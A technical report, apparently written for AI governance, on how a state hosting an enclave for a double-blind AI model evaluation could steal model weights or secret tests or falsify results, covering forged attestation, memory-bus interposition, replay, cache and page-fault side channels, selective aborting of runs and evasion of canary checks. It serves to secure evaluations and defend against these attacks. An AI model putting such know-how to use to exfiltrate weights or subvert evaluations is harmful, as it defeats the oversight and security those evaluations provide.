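# Physical and side-channel attacks on enclaves by the party that hosts the hardware

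## Enclaves, attestation and the party that holds the machine

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area inside a computer. The hardware is meant to prevent whoever runs the machine from reading or altering the code and data in that area. Cloud companies rent enclaves to customers who would rather not trust the company's staff with their data. Researchers on AI agreements have proposed a more demanding use, in which two rival states test an AI model together inside an enclave.

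In such a test, the developer state owns the model. It is willing to let the evaluator state learn how the model behaves, but it wants to keep the weights secret, because anyone who obtains these numbers, which make up the trained model, can copy it. The evaluator state supplies the tests and relies on the result. It wants to keep the tests secret, because a developer who had read them could train a model to pass. Each side therefore sends its secret, encrypted, to an enclave. The model answers the tests there, and only an agreed result comes out.

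The host is the party that physically possesses the machine and controls its ordinary software. It may be the developer state, the evaluator state or a third party. Anthropic, the AI company, describes the same three roles in commercial services: a model owner, a data owner and a service provider. A commercial provider usually wants to keep both customers. But a state that hosts a rival's model may want the weights more than a successful evaluation, and a state that hosts the test of its own model may want to read the tests or improve the score.

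### What the host controls

A processor carries out instructions in its cores. Each core has a few registers, which hold the numbers it is working on. The same piece of silicon also contains caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. The rest of the data is in main memory, on separate modules that plug into sockets on the circuit board. A memory controller on the processor exchanges data with those modules over a set of electrical lines called the memory bus. Anyone who can open the machine can reach the modules and the bus, but getting inside the processor takes specialised equipment. A graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic for a large model, has its own cores, caches and memory.

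*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how a computer loads its software in layers. Code in read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, which sets up memory and devices. The firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. On a shared server, a hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor starts, schedules and stops them. It also manages their memory, so it can normally read all of it. On an ordinary server, the host could therefore copy out the weights and the tests.

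### How an enclave keeps the host's software out

Enclave hardware combines several mechanisms, and AMD's version is a clear example. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes it from the hardware up. The first mechanism is isolation. The processor keeps a table with one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, which records the virtual machine that owns the page and the address where the page should appear in that machine's memory. When the protected machine reads its own memory, the processor checks the entry. If the hypervisor has substituted a different page, the entry lacks a mark that only the protected machine can set, and the machine gets an error instead of false data.

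Isolation does not protect data on the memory modules, so the memory controller encrypts data leaving the processor and decrypts it on return. Data in the caches is unencrypted. A small separate processor on the same chip generates a key for each virtual machine, and no software on the main cores can read it. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so the same data at two addresses produces different ciphertexts.

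Neither mechanism tells a distant party which software is running. That is the job of the measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software at launch. AMD's chip builds it page by page. If $d_i$ is the value after $i$ pages, then

$$d_{i+1} = \text{SHA-384}\big(d_i,\ \text{SHA-384}(\text{page}),\ \text{address},\ \text{type},\ \text{permissions}\big)$$

Each value depends on the one before, so a single changed byte, or the same pages in another order, gives a different final number.

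Attestation turns the measurement into evidence. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware versions and, on AMD chips, 64 bytes that the software inside may choose. The signature is worth something only because the attestation key, the secret key behind it, leads back to a secret in the chip:

- On AMD processors, the factory fuses secrets into the silicon. The chip derives its attestation key from those secrets and the firmware versions through a one-way function. AMD certifies the matching public key with an intermediate key, which AMD's root key certifies in turn.
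- On Intel processors with a single package, the fuses hold a provisioning root key. The chip derives a certification key from it, and that key certifies the attestation key, which a special Intel enclave creates on the machine and uses to sign reports.

*Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021), Intel's own description of the scheme, adds that Intel stores a copy of each provisioning root key to issue certificates. On servers with several processors, the machine generates its platform keys at random, and Intel's registration service receives copies of the ones it needs. This is awkward between states because, as Gloria Z points out, anyone who can use a vendor's keys can produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip. She thinks it is probably unacceptable to rely only on vendors from one country. The vendor is part of the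 trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, and no one can tell from a report that the vendor has betrayed that trust.

The last mechanism is key release, in which the owner of a secret withholds the decryption key until it has accepted the enclave's attestation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers proprietary models on other people's machines, describes a key-release authority that compares the attestation report with the model owner's policy and releases the key only if they match.

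### One evaluation, step by step

For two states, a run could go as follows.

1. Both states agree on the software: the operating system, the program that puts the tests to the model, and the rules for what may leave. Each builds it from source and computes the expected measurement. The two builds must match byte for byte, since even an embedded timestamp changes the hash.
2. The host starts the enclave with that software, and the hardware measures it. The software holds no secrets yet. The host can read it before it runs, so anything confidential has to arrive later.
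3. The software inside creates a fresh pair of keys. It requests a report that includes a hash of the public key and of a random number from each state. The random numbers show that the report is new, and the key ties the encrypted connection to this particular enclave.
4. Each state checks the signature and the certificates up to its own stored copy of the vendor's root key. It also checks that the vendor has not revoked the certificate, that the firmware is recent enough, that debugging is off and that the measurement is the expected one.
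5. The developer state releases the key for the weights and the evaluator state releases the key for the tests, both over the connection from step 3.
6. The software decrypts the weights and tests and compares their hashes with the agreed ones. It has to do this itself because the launch measurement does not cover data that arrives afterwards. Then it runs the tests.
7. The software signs the agreed result with its key from step 3 and sends it to both states.

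The host carries every message in this exchange and can block any of them. It can also switch off the power, and no vendor claims to prevent that. A more dangerous attack is possible in step 4. A host that had obtained a valid attestation key could run any software it chose outside an enclave and sign a report with the expected measurement. Both states would then send it their keys, and the procedure would not reveal the forgery.

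As Asad and colleagues explain, the measurement in a genuine report identifies the software but gives no assurance about how it behaves. If the agreed software has a flaw that lets the tests leak, the hardware will still attest to that software. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, describes a related problem in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). In the cloud offers for confidential virtual machines that it examined, the provider supplies some of the first software to run in the virtual machine, often without letting customers review it. Two states with dedicated hardware could avoid this, but ANSSI expects that to take expert engineering.

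### Four products

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single program, or part of one, within an ordinary operating system. This keeps the trusted software small, but developers must usually split their program into protected and unprotected parts, or add a compatibility layer that they must also trust.

Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. A special processor mode separates this "confidential virtual machine" from the hypervisor.

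AMD SEV-SNP also protects a whole virtual machine. AMD first encrypted memory with one key for the whole system, then gave each virtual machine its own key, then encrypted the registers, and with SEV-SNP added the page table described above. Existing software runs on TDX and SEV-SNP with few or no changes.

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends a confidential virtual machine to the GPU. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the mode needs an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, preferably SEV-SNP. In the older arrangement, the processor and GPU exchange encrypted data through memory that the host can read. Newer hardware can encrypt the link itself if both ends support it. The GPU has its own secret and attestation, so an evaluator has to check two reports from at least two chips. Any weakness in the processor's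 enclave also weakens the model's protection, because the processor's side handles the keys.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Confidentiality means that the host cannot read the protected data, and integrity means that it cannot change the data unnoticed. Freshness means that memory always returns the latest value written. Without freshness, the host can mount a replay attack. Suppose the evaluation program keeps a count of failed tests. The host records the encrypted memory when the count is 3 and restores that recording when the count has reached 40. The old ciphertext is genuine, so it decrypts correctly and the program continues from 3.

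The first version of SGX protected freshness, even against an attacker on the memory bus. It kept counters for the protected memory in a tree, with each level protecting the one below and the top level stored inside the processor, where the host couldn't reach it. If an attacker replayed an old value, it would not match its counters. But every memory access could require more accesses to fetch parts of the tree. According to Johnson and colleagues, each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight but uses more bandwidth and storage. A bigger top level takes up space on the chip and increases the protected memory only in proportion.

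So Intel removed the tree from its servers. According to an Intel support page, this increased the protected memory from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor. At two bytes per number, 256 megabytes holds about 130 million weights, far too few for a large language model, so the old design could not have held the evaluation described here. Intel kept protection against software by other means. One spare bit beside each line of memory records whether an enclave wrote that line. Ordinary software that reads an enclave's line gets a fixed value, and if an enclave finds that ordinary software has overwritten one of its lines, the system disables SGX. Firmware also checks at start-up that no two addresses inside the protected area point to the same memory location.

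These substitutes assume that the attacker works through the processor. Johnson and colleagues stated the loss openly in a comparison of the two designs, and Intel (2026), a technical paper on memory protection, sets out the position for SGX and TDX today. Both documents promise all three properties against software. Against physical attacks the answers are different:

| Protection against physical attacks | Original SGX | Server SGX, 2021 | SGX and TDX, "logical integrity" | SGX and TDX, "cryptographic integrity" |
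|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | No | Partial |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No | No |

Confidentiality is only "partial" because the memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext under a given key. Intel compares the method to a codebook. Each 64-byte line of memory consists of four blocks, and an attacker who watches one address for long enough can compile a dictionary for each block. If a block takes only a few possible values, the attacker can soon tell which one is there. The encryption works as intended against someone who removes the memory modules after shutdown and sees each ciphertext once, but a host that watches a running machine can learn much more.

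Cryptographic integrity mode adds a short check value to each line of memory. The processor computes this value from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, so the check will normally fail if the host alters the ciphertext. The calculation includes no counter, however, so the check will pass if the host restores an old ciphertext together with its old check value.

AMD's promise sounds stronger, but the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020) excludes devices on the memory bus from it. The paper states that a virtual machine that can read a private page "must always read the value it last wrote". The page table enforces this, but it governs only accesses that go through the processor, so a device on the memory bus bypasses it.

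### What the vendors promise and what they exclude

AMD and Intel promise broad protection against a host that attacks only through software. AMD says the hypervisor, the host's firmware, the device drivers and all other virtual machines are "assumed to be malicious, potentially conspiring with other untrusted components". Intel likewise designs TDX to keep out the hypervisor, the operating system and the cloud administrator.

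AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all exclude some physical attacks from what their enclaves are meant to protect against. AMD's white paper covers the theft of memory modules from a machine that is off, but places attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope because they are "very complex" and need considerable access and resources. After researchers attacked DDR5, the newest type of server memory, in October 2025, AMD's bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel (2025) took the same position on two earlier attacks and declined to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It advised those who rely on attestation to understand "the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". A day later, Intel stated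 in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the DDR5 attack changed nothing. NVIDIA's list of what its design does not protect against ends with "side channels, or physical attack".

Protection against side channels, the indirect signals such as timing or access patterns that reveal secrets, is partial. AMD offers optional defences against some of them, but no specific hardware defence against those that use shared structures such as caches, and it asks programmers to write sensitive code so that it does not leak. Intel likewise refers developers to its coding guidance for leaks through cache timing. The defences also change over time. AMD's newer chips can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, which closes one channel that researchers had used. Asad and colleagues report that AMD's firmware now checks at start-up for memory modules that misstate their layout and records the check in the attestation report.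 A device on the bus can still see the ciphertext, though, because the data has already left the processor when it reaches the bus.

In October 2025, ANSSI recommended enclaves as an extra layer of defence but judged them not secure enough "against a hostile administrator performing targeted, active attacks", even without physical access. It distinguishes four kinds of attacker: other customers on the same machine, a malicious administrator, an attacker with physical access, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. The vendors' security target excludes physical attackers and supply-chain attackers, including states.

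### The dispute over scope

The vendors' defenders hold that the physical attacks of 2025 broke no promise, since AMD published its exclusion in January 2020 and Intel its comparison in March 2021. Asad and colleagues, who work at the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, write that the attacks "confirm rather than refute the placement of physical attacks outside the threat model". They also acknowledge that this requires customers to trust the hardware's keeper, which in most clouds is the same company they distrust to run the hypervisor.

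Critics find that division untenable. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier concedes that an attacker needs physical access to the machine, but argues that this is "exactly the threat model" enclaves are meant to withstand. A news article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), quotes Moore, a security specialist with more than thirty years' experience, who was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". The article also describes public assurances about enclaves from more than a dozen organisations as confusing, misleading or false. Some users add further protections. Meta told the reporter that its WhatsApp service has safeguards that would stop such an attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that the attacker could extract secrets from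 the AMD enclave.

Critics find their best evidence in the vendors' sales material. NVIDIA's *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, from 2023, says that the enclave blocks access by infrastructure owners "or anyone with physical access to the servers", which contradicts the threat model above. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* offers model owners cryptographic assurance that their weights are safe "even on infrastructure they do not own". *SEV-SNP Overview*, a slide deck by the AMD engineer Singh, recommends the product for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted". A buyer who read only these documents would reasonably conclude that the products are secure even when the host is hostile.

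The vendors are right that their threat models exclude physical attacks, and an adviser should rely on those models rather than the marketing. But the vendors' reason for the exclusion is weaker than it used to be. Schneier describes the October 2025 attack as cheap and simple, requiring about three minutes of work and a small piece of hardware placed between one memory module and its socket. The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which a host already has.

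The exclusion is tolerable in a commercial cloud, where cameras and locked cages deter a rogue technician and the company risks its reputation. Between states those restraints are weak or absent, and Gloria Z counts physical attacks, side channels and collusion by the vendor as in scope for a treaty. ANSSI advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by the provider to move to a provider they trust or to run their own hardware under physical guard. Rival states may have no provider they both trust, and if one runs its own hardware, the other is exposed to the targeted attack by the host that ANSSI warns about.

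## Deciding what the evaluation must protect: honest results, secret weights and secret tests

What a host could gain from an attack depends on its role in the evaluation. If the developer state hosts the hardware, it may want to read the tests or make its model look safer than it is. If the evaluator state hosts it, that state may want the weights, but it could also gain by making a rival's model look dangerous. A third-party host may want the tests or the weights, for itself or for an ally.

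An evaluator state itself relies on the result, but it might still want a false one if it needs to persuade others, such as allied governments deciding on sanctions or a treaty body that can order a model's withdrawal. A signed result from an enclave would persuade them better than the state's own word.

So far, the choice of host has been a practical matter. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) announced the first evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model in which neither side saw the other's secret. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the pilot, gives more detail in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluation organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts in enclaves on Google's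 own cloud, so the developer's company supplied the machines. In the procedure that *Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out, "one party elects to launch (and pay for)" the enclave. This choice is mostly about cost when the parties are companies, but between rival states it determines which attacks are worth attempting.

Imamura (2026) similarly argues in *Attestable Audit* that a developer hosting its own software audit in an enclave could forge the certificates, and that a malicious outside host could steal the developer's proprietary inputs.

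### What the host would have to break

Three protections stand in the host's way: attestation, the secrecy of the enclave's memory and the integrity of the run.

To steal the weights or the tests, the host can break the secrecy of a genuine enclave's memory by watching the enclave until the data or the decryption key leaks. It can instead forge an attestation so that the owner sends the key straight to the host.

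The host can also falsify a result by breaking the integrity of a run in a genuine enclave, for instance by restoring old memory contents, or by forging an attestation and signing any score it likes. If it can read the private key that the enclave uses to sign the result, it can put a valid signature on a different score, even though the enclave is genuine and the tests ran correctly. A host that can only read memory may therefore be able to falsify the result.

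### How one forged report serves both theft and falsification

A host with a valid attestation key can pass off an ordinary computer as the agreed enclave. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in a poster on their *TEE.fail* attack, report extracting such a key from fully updated Intel machines. With the attestation key, the host can forge a report for a key pair it created itself, which lets it both decrypt what the owners send and sign the result.

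A state that hosts the hardware and successfully attacks the enclave would get the model's weights if it is the evaluator, or the tests if it is the developer. In either case, anyone who trusts the enclave's attestation report would also accept a score from software that never ran.

Researchers have carried out both kinds of attack on real systems. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, an attack on Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data in enclaves. The attackers joined its test network with a forged attestation and received the consensus seed, its master secret, which corresponds to theft through key release. Chuang and colleagues came closer to falsification. They ran a language-model application without an enclave while passing NVIDIA's attestation, and they could present a GPU report from a different computer as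 their own. They also showed that a malicious operator of BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that relies on TDX, could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

An evaluator state that steals the weights would, if careful, still return the correct score. It can run its own tests on the weights on ordinary machines and sign the true result, which a later rerun would confirm. A correct score is therefore no evidence that the weights are still secret.

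### Why slow leaks matter: the size of a key

Many side channels leak slowly, which might suggest that a large model is safe because of its size. The time needed is

$$t = \frac{\text{size of the secret in bits}}{\text{bits leaked per second}}$$

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each has $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. If an attack leaked one bit per second, the host would need about 250,000 years to copy the model, but only a little over four minutes to copy a 256-bit key.

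The table adds two secrets of intermediate size, with assumed lengths for illustration:

| Secret | Bits | At 1 bit per second | At 1,000 bits per second | At 1 million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds | Under 1 millisecond |
| Description of the architecture, 1,000 characters | 8,000 | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| 1,000 tests of 1,000 characters each | 8 million | 93 days | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds |
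| A trillion weights at one byte each | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 250 years | 93 days |

The host needs only the key to steal the weights, because it usually has the encrypted file already. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the encrypted weights sit in ordinary storage outside the enclave, where the host can copy them at full speed. It can then keep the copy until it gets the key, perhaps years later, through a new attack or a weakness in the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Changing the key after the evaluation doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts the old copy.

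Other short keys can be just as valuable. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network without forging anything. They read one node's private key out of its enclave and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network.

A fresh key for each run helps against very slow channels, because a partial leak of one key is useless against the next. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial evaluation by the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic that took under two hours once the model and dataset were in the enclave. In two hours, a channel that leaks one bit every 28 seconds leaks a whole 256-bit key. The safe rate is somewhat lower, because a host that has most of a key can guess the rest.

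A host that only listens to a side channel cannot shorten these times by compressing the weights, because it cannot compress data it hasn't yet read. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider a thief who already has the unencrypted weights and needs to smuggle them out over a network. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then repaired it with further training on a billion words and word fragments. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They think attackers could shrink weights 16 to 100 times, starting from 16 bits per parameter. For the trillion-parameter model, even that much compression would only cut 250,000 years to between 32,000 and 5,000.

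A flaw or hidden function in the agreed software could also leak secret data by hiding it in the official score report. With a 1,000-byte report per run, leaking the weights would take a billion runs, but a single report could hold 31 keys. The two states should therefore keep the report short and fix its format in advance.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a leak lasting months or years may yield a model that is no longer worth having. This may reduce the harm if the weights themselves leak slowly, but not if the key leaks, because the whole model then becomes readable at once.

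### Which harms can be undone

Stolen weights cannot be recalled. The thief can copy them, run them without the developer's safeguards and retrain them. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that extracting a powerful model may require only one compromised device, while secretly training one would require many. Theft may also leave no trace. Brown and colleagues recommend a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a stolen copy, as a cheap and effective measure. But the developer can find the watermark only by examining the suspect weights, and a rival state that uses the model only in its own secure facilities will not provide them.

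A rerun can correct a false result if someone suspects the error. But once a dangerous model has passed, the developer state may deploy it widely or publish it before anyone reruns the evaluation. A false result is therefore easiest to repair if no irreversible decision depends on a single run.

Stolen tests fall between these cases. If the developer state had to fix a hash of its weights before the evaluator state released the tests, it cannot use the stolen tests to improve that model's score, but it can train its next model on them. The evaluator state can respond by writing new tests, which takes time and expertise. But *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* mentions that test material may contain dangerous information, for instance about bioweapons, and new tests do not undo such a leak. The 2024 trial avoided this risk because, according to OpenMined,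 it used the public model GPT-2 and public biology questions.

| | False result | Weight theft | Test theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host that gains | Developer state or evaluator state | Evaluator state or third party | Developer state or third party |
| Protection it must break | Attestation, integrity of the run, or secrecy of the signing key | Attestation or secrecy of memory | Attestation or secrecy of memory |
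| Possible repair | Rerun, if no one has yet acted on the result | None | New tests, unless the old ones contain dangerous information |
| Possible sign | A rerun elsewhere gives a different score | A watermark, if the stolen model surfaces | The next model does much better on old tests than on new ones |

If the evaluator state hosts the hardware, protecting the weights should come first, because a leak is permanent and hard to notice. But if the developer state hosts it, the host already has the weights, and the main concern is that it could falsify the result.

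### What repeated runs and canary tests add

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that states in an agreement are covert adversaries, parties that will cheat only if they expect not to be caught. Cheating does not pay if

$$P(\text{detection}) \times \text{cost of being caught} > \text{expected gain}$$

This helps the defender, because one detected attempt can be enough. Cankaya adds that an attacker can rehearse on a replica until the attack works reliably, and can pass off a detected anomaly as a malfunction.

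The inequality is much easier to satisfy for falsification than for theft. A rerun with another host may contradict a false score, and the prospect of a rerun deters a host that would otherwise cheat. But a rerun does not reveal that someone has copied the weights, and it exposes the weights to another machine.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes this conflict in a design for testing models inside enclaves. If the parties repeat the test on several makes of enclave, they can later choose which attestation to trust, but a single broken enclave can leak the model and the tests. Suppose each of three makes has an independent 10% chance of being broken. The chance that a host can falsify all three results is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one enclave leaks the weights is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. In practice the chances are not independent, because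 a host that can attack one machine's memory can probably attack another's. If all three makes always failed together, both figures would be 10%, the same as with one enclave.

Canary tests are a check that takes fewer resources. The evaluator state hides questions with known correct outputs among the real ones, and a wrong output shows that something has interfered with the run. But the evaluator state cannot know in advance how a secret model will answer. It could ask the same question twice, or run a public model in the same enclave and compare the outputs with those from its own copy of that model.

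An honest run may not reproduce an earlier one exactly, because models usually choose each word partly at random, and small differences in arithmetic remain even when both runs start from the same random seed. Rinberg and colleagues calculate how likely each output would be in an honest run with that seed, and flag those that are too unlikely. They report that a closely related method can almost always detect a compressed version of the model within 300 words or word fragments. The check requires a trusted computer with the weights and the prompts, so two rival states would need another enclave to run it.

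Canaries work best against a host that tampers without being able to read the tests. A host that has forged an attestation and can read them may recognise the duplicates and the public model, return correct results for those and falsify the rest.

### A host that aborts runs with bad results

Any host can switch off the power, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude such denial-of-service attacks from their threat model. Outages matter more in an evaluation than in an ordinary service, because a host can falsify the result by stopping only the runs with bad scores, even if every enclave and signature is genuine.

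Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing any one run, because its score varies around a level just below the threshold. If the host can abort failed runs and blame technical faults, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Imamura describes a similar problem with audits. A developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so a certificate shows that one audit gave a certain result but not whether others failed.

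To abort selectively, the host must learn the score before the other state receives it. If the developer state is the host and the software sends the result to both states, the developer state may not need an attack, because it can open its own copy and block the evaluator state's. The software should therefore withhold the developer state's copy until the evaluator state has confirmed receipt. The running time or the length of the final message could also reveal the score. The host needs only one bit, pass or fail, so the software should send a message of fixed length at a fixed time.

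Both states can count attempts by tracking key releases. If the agreed software never stores the keys, each new run needs a new key from each owner, so neither state can start one without the other's knowledge. The states can agree on the number of runs beforehand and record every run that begins. They also need a rule for unfinished runs. Counting each one as a failure would restrain the developer state if it hosts, but if the evaluator state hosts, it could fail a rival's model by cutting the power. It is fairer to count unexplained aborts against the host, whichever state that is.

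Some aborts will be innocent, and Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every technical fault as a violation. Before the evaluation starts, the states could measure how often honest runs crash. If one in twenty does, and the crashes are independent, three runs in a row would all crash by chance about once in 8,000 tries. The evaluation also needs a deadline, because a developer state could otherwise delay it indefinitely while continuing to use its model. These rules don't depend on better hardware, and they would still be needed if the hardware improved.

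### A host that alters a few answers

A small change can decide a result near a threshold. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on 500 prompts per benchmark in three computer set-ups. Its accuracy was 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and its rate of toxic answers was 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7%. They attribute the differences to random sampling of words. Each answer counts for 0.2 percentage points, so the toxicity rates differ by at most about four answers. If the limit were 2%, a host could turn a fail into a pass with changes that look like ordinary noise.

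Canary tests are weak against such small changes. If a host alters a fraction $a$ of the answers without knowing which are canaries, the chance that $n$ canaries reveal it is about

$$1 - (1 - a)^n$$

With 60 canaries, the evaluator state would notice changes to 5% of the answers about 95% of the time, but changes to 0.5% only about 26% of the time. Canaries also wouldn't reveal tampering if the host left the answers alone and changed the running total. The evaluator state can recount the score itself if the agreement lets it see the answers.

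Better protection comes from the design of the test. More questions reduce the noise, and rerunning the test whenever a score is close to the limit removes most of the gain from changing a few answers. A host would then have to alter many answers, which canaries are good at detecting.

### A host that learns only the architecture

Pattern Labs and Anthropic count a model's architecture, as well as its weights, among the secrets an enclave should protect. The architecture is the arrangement of the model's calculations, such as the number and size of its layers. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Their company, Tinfoil, took part in a demonstration that ran a model with about 744 billion parameters on eight GPUs in a confidential-computing set-up.

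The host may learn the model's size without breaking any of the enclave's protections. It stores the encrypted weights, and the length of that file gives a good estimate of the number of parameters. It also knows how many GPUs the model needs and how long each run takes. The developer state can pad the file and make each run take a fixed time, but that takes extra storage and computing time.

Knowledge of the architecture may save a rival months of research and can show an attacker which parts of memory to watch, although it does not give the host a working model. Once this knowledge leaks, it cannot be made secret again, and the same is true of the weights. The developer state should decide which facts about the architecture it is willing to reveal before it sends anything, because an enclave that keeps every weight secret may still disclose several of these facts.

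## Checking what an Intel host can learn through caches, page faults and speculation

A customer on a shared server can sometimes learn about another customer's program by measuring how it affects the caches they share. The measurements are noisy because other programs use the same caches, and the attacker can't choose when the target program runs. A hostile host avoids both problems because it decides which core the enclave runs on, what else runs there and when to interrupt it. It also has some control over the page tables, which record where each page of memory is, so it can block the enclave's access to a page at any moment.

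Xu, Cui and Peinado explain in *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015) that noise had mostly confined earlier side-channel attacks to targets such as cryptographic keys. A program uses the same key repeatedly, so an attacker can average over many runs. An operating system that controls the machine can get a noise-free record from one run, which lets it steal data that the program handles only once, such as secret tests.

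The host can carry out every attack in this section with software alone. Guards and cameras around the machine would not notice anything.

### How a table lookup reveals a secret

Suppose the evaluation software marks a multiple-choice test. For each question it reads one entry from a table that has an entry for each possible correct answer, A to D. The host cannot read the entry, because the memory is encrypted, but it may be able to see where the program reads:

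| Question | Secret answer | Entry the program reads | What the host observes, with one entry per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | Third | Page 3 |
| 2 | A | First | Page 1 |
| 3 | D | Fourth | Page 4 |

The host has a copy of the agreed software, so it knows the table's layout and can translate 3, 1, 4 back into C, A, D.

If the whole table fits on one page, the host sees the same page three times and learns nothing. The cache shows accesses in finer detail because it stores memory in 64-byte lines. If each line holds one entry, the host can again tell all four answers apart, but if each holds two, it learns only which pair contains the answer. If all entries are equally likely and the host can distinguish $g$ groups of equal size, each lookup reveals $\log_2 g$ bits.

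### Page faults

When a program accesses a page that the page tables mark as unavailable, the processor stops the program and hands control to the operating system. This is a page fault, and ordinary systems use it to bring data back from disk. SGX leaves the page tables under the control of the host's operating system, so a hostile host can mark pages as unavailable, record each fault, restore the page and let the enclave continue.

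SGX hides the position within the page, so the host sees only which 4-kilobyte page the enclave touched. Xu and colleagues got around this by using the order of the faults. The pages a program visited just before often show which of two functions on the same page it accessed.

"Controlled-Channel Attacks" reports tests of a page-fault attack, made before SGX hardware was in use, on two research systems: Haven, which relies on SGX's design, and InkTag, which uses a trusted hypervisor. The attack recovered all 39,719 words of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* from a program that draws text on a screen, without error in all ten runs on each system. It recovered 88% of the words exactly from a spell checker on Haven, after a language model had resolved the ambiguous ones. It also recovered the outlines of photographs. The text-drawing program ran 3.7 times slower under attack on Haven and 32 times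 slower on InkTag.

Intel did not close this channel in SGX. Intel leaves it to developers to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets, as Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) note in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*.

TDX is stricter because a trusted Intel program, the TDX module, keeps the page tables for a virtual machine's private memory, and the host cannot edit them. The host still has to manage memory, so the module accepts requests to block a range of addresses temporarily. Google's security review of TDX (2023) listed blocked pages as a possible side channel. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) then showed on real processors that a host can use these requests to record which pages a virtual machine accesses and in what order.

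### Cache timing

In *Software Grand Exposure*, Brasser, Müller and colleagues (2017) applied Prime+Probe, a well-known cache attack, to SGX. The attacker first fills the cache with its own data. The enclave then runs, and its memory accesses push some of that data out. The attacker reads its data again and times each read. A slow read means the enclave used that part of the cache.

Brasser and colleagues controlled the host, so they could remove most of the noise from their measurements. They ran the enclave on a core shared only with the attack program, reduced interruptions and measured with the processor's built-in event counters. In 300 runs they read 70% of the bits of a 2,048-bit RSA key, which is enough to work out the rest. They also attacked a program that indexes human DNA, and could tell whether a person's genome contained a particular repeating sequence. Because that program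 was not cryptographic, its developers would have had little reason to guard against such leaks.

Other teams got similar results that year. *SGX-Timing* describes stealing an AES key from an enclave in under ten seconds, although the AES implementation was old and had a known weakness. *Malware Guard Extension* (2017) describes an attacker who lacked the host's privileges but still got 96% of an RSA key from a single recording, working from a second enclave on the same machine.

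Intel again relied on careful programming, and its development kit for SGX included versions of cryptographic algorithms that resist cache attacks. These protect the keys those algorithms use, but not other code, such as the DNA program.

### Single-stepping

A host can also interrupt an enclave so often that it executes only one instruction at a time. SGX-Step, a free research tool, does this with the processor's timer. After each instruction, the host checks which page the enclave used, so it can count the instructions executed on each page, which a page trace alone doesn't show. If one branch takes 17 instructions and another takes 18, the host can tell which one ran.

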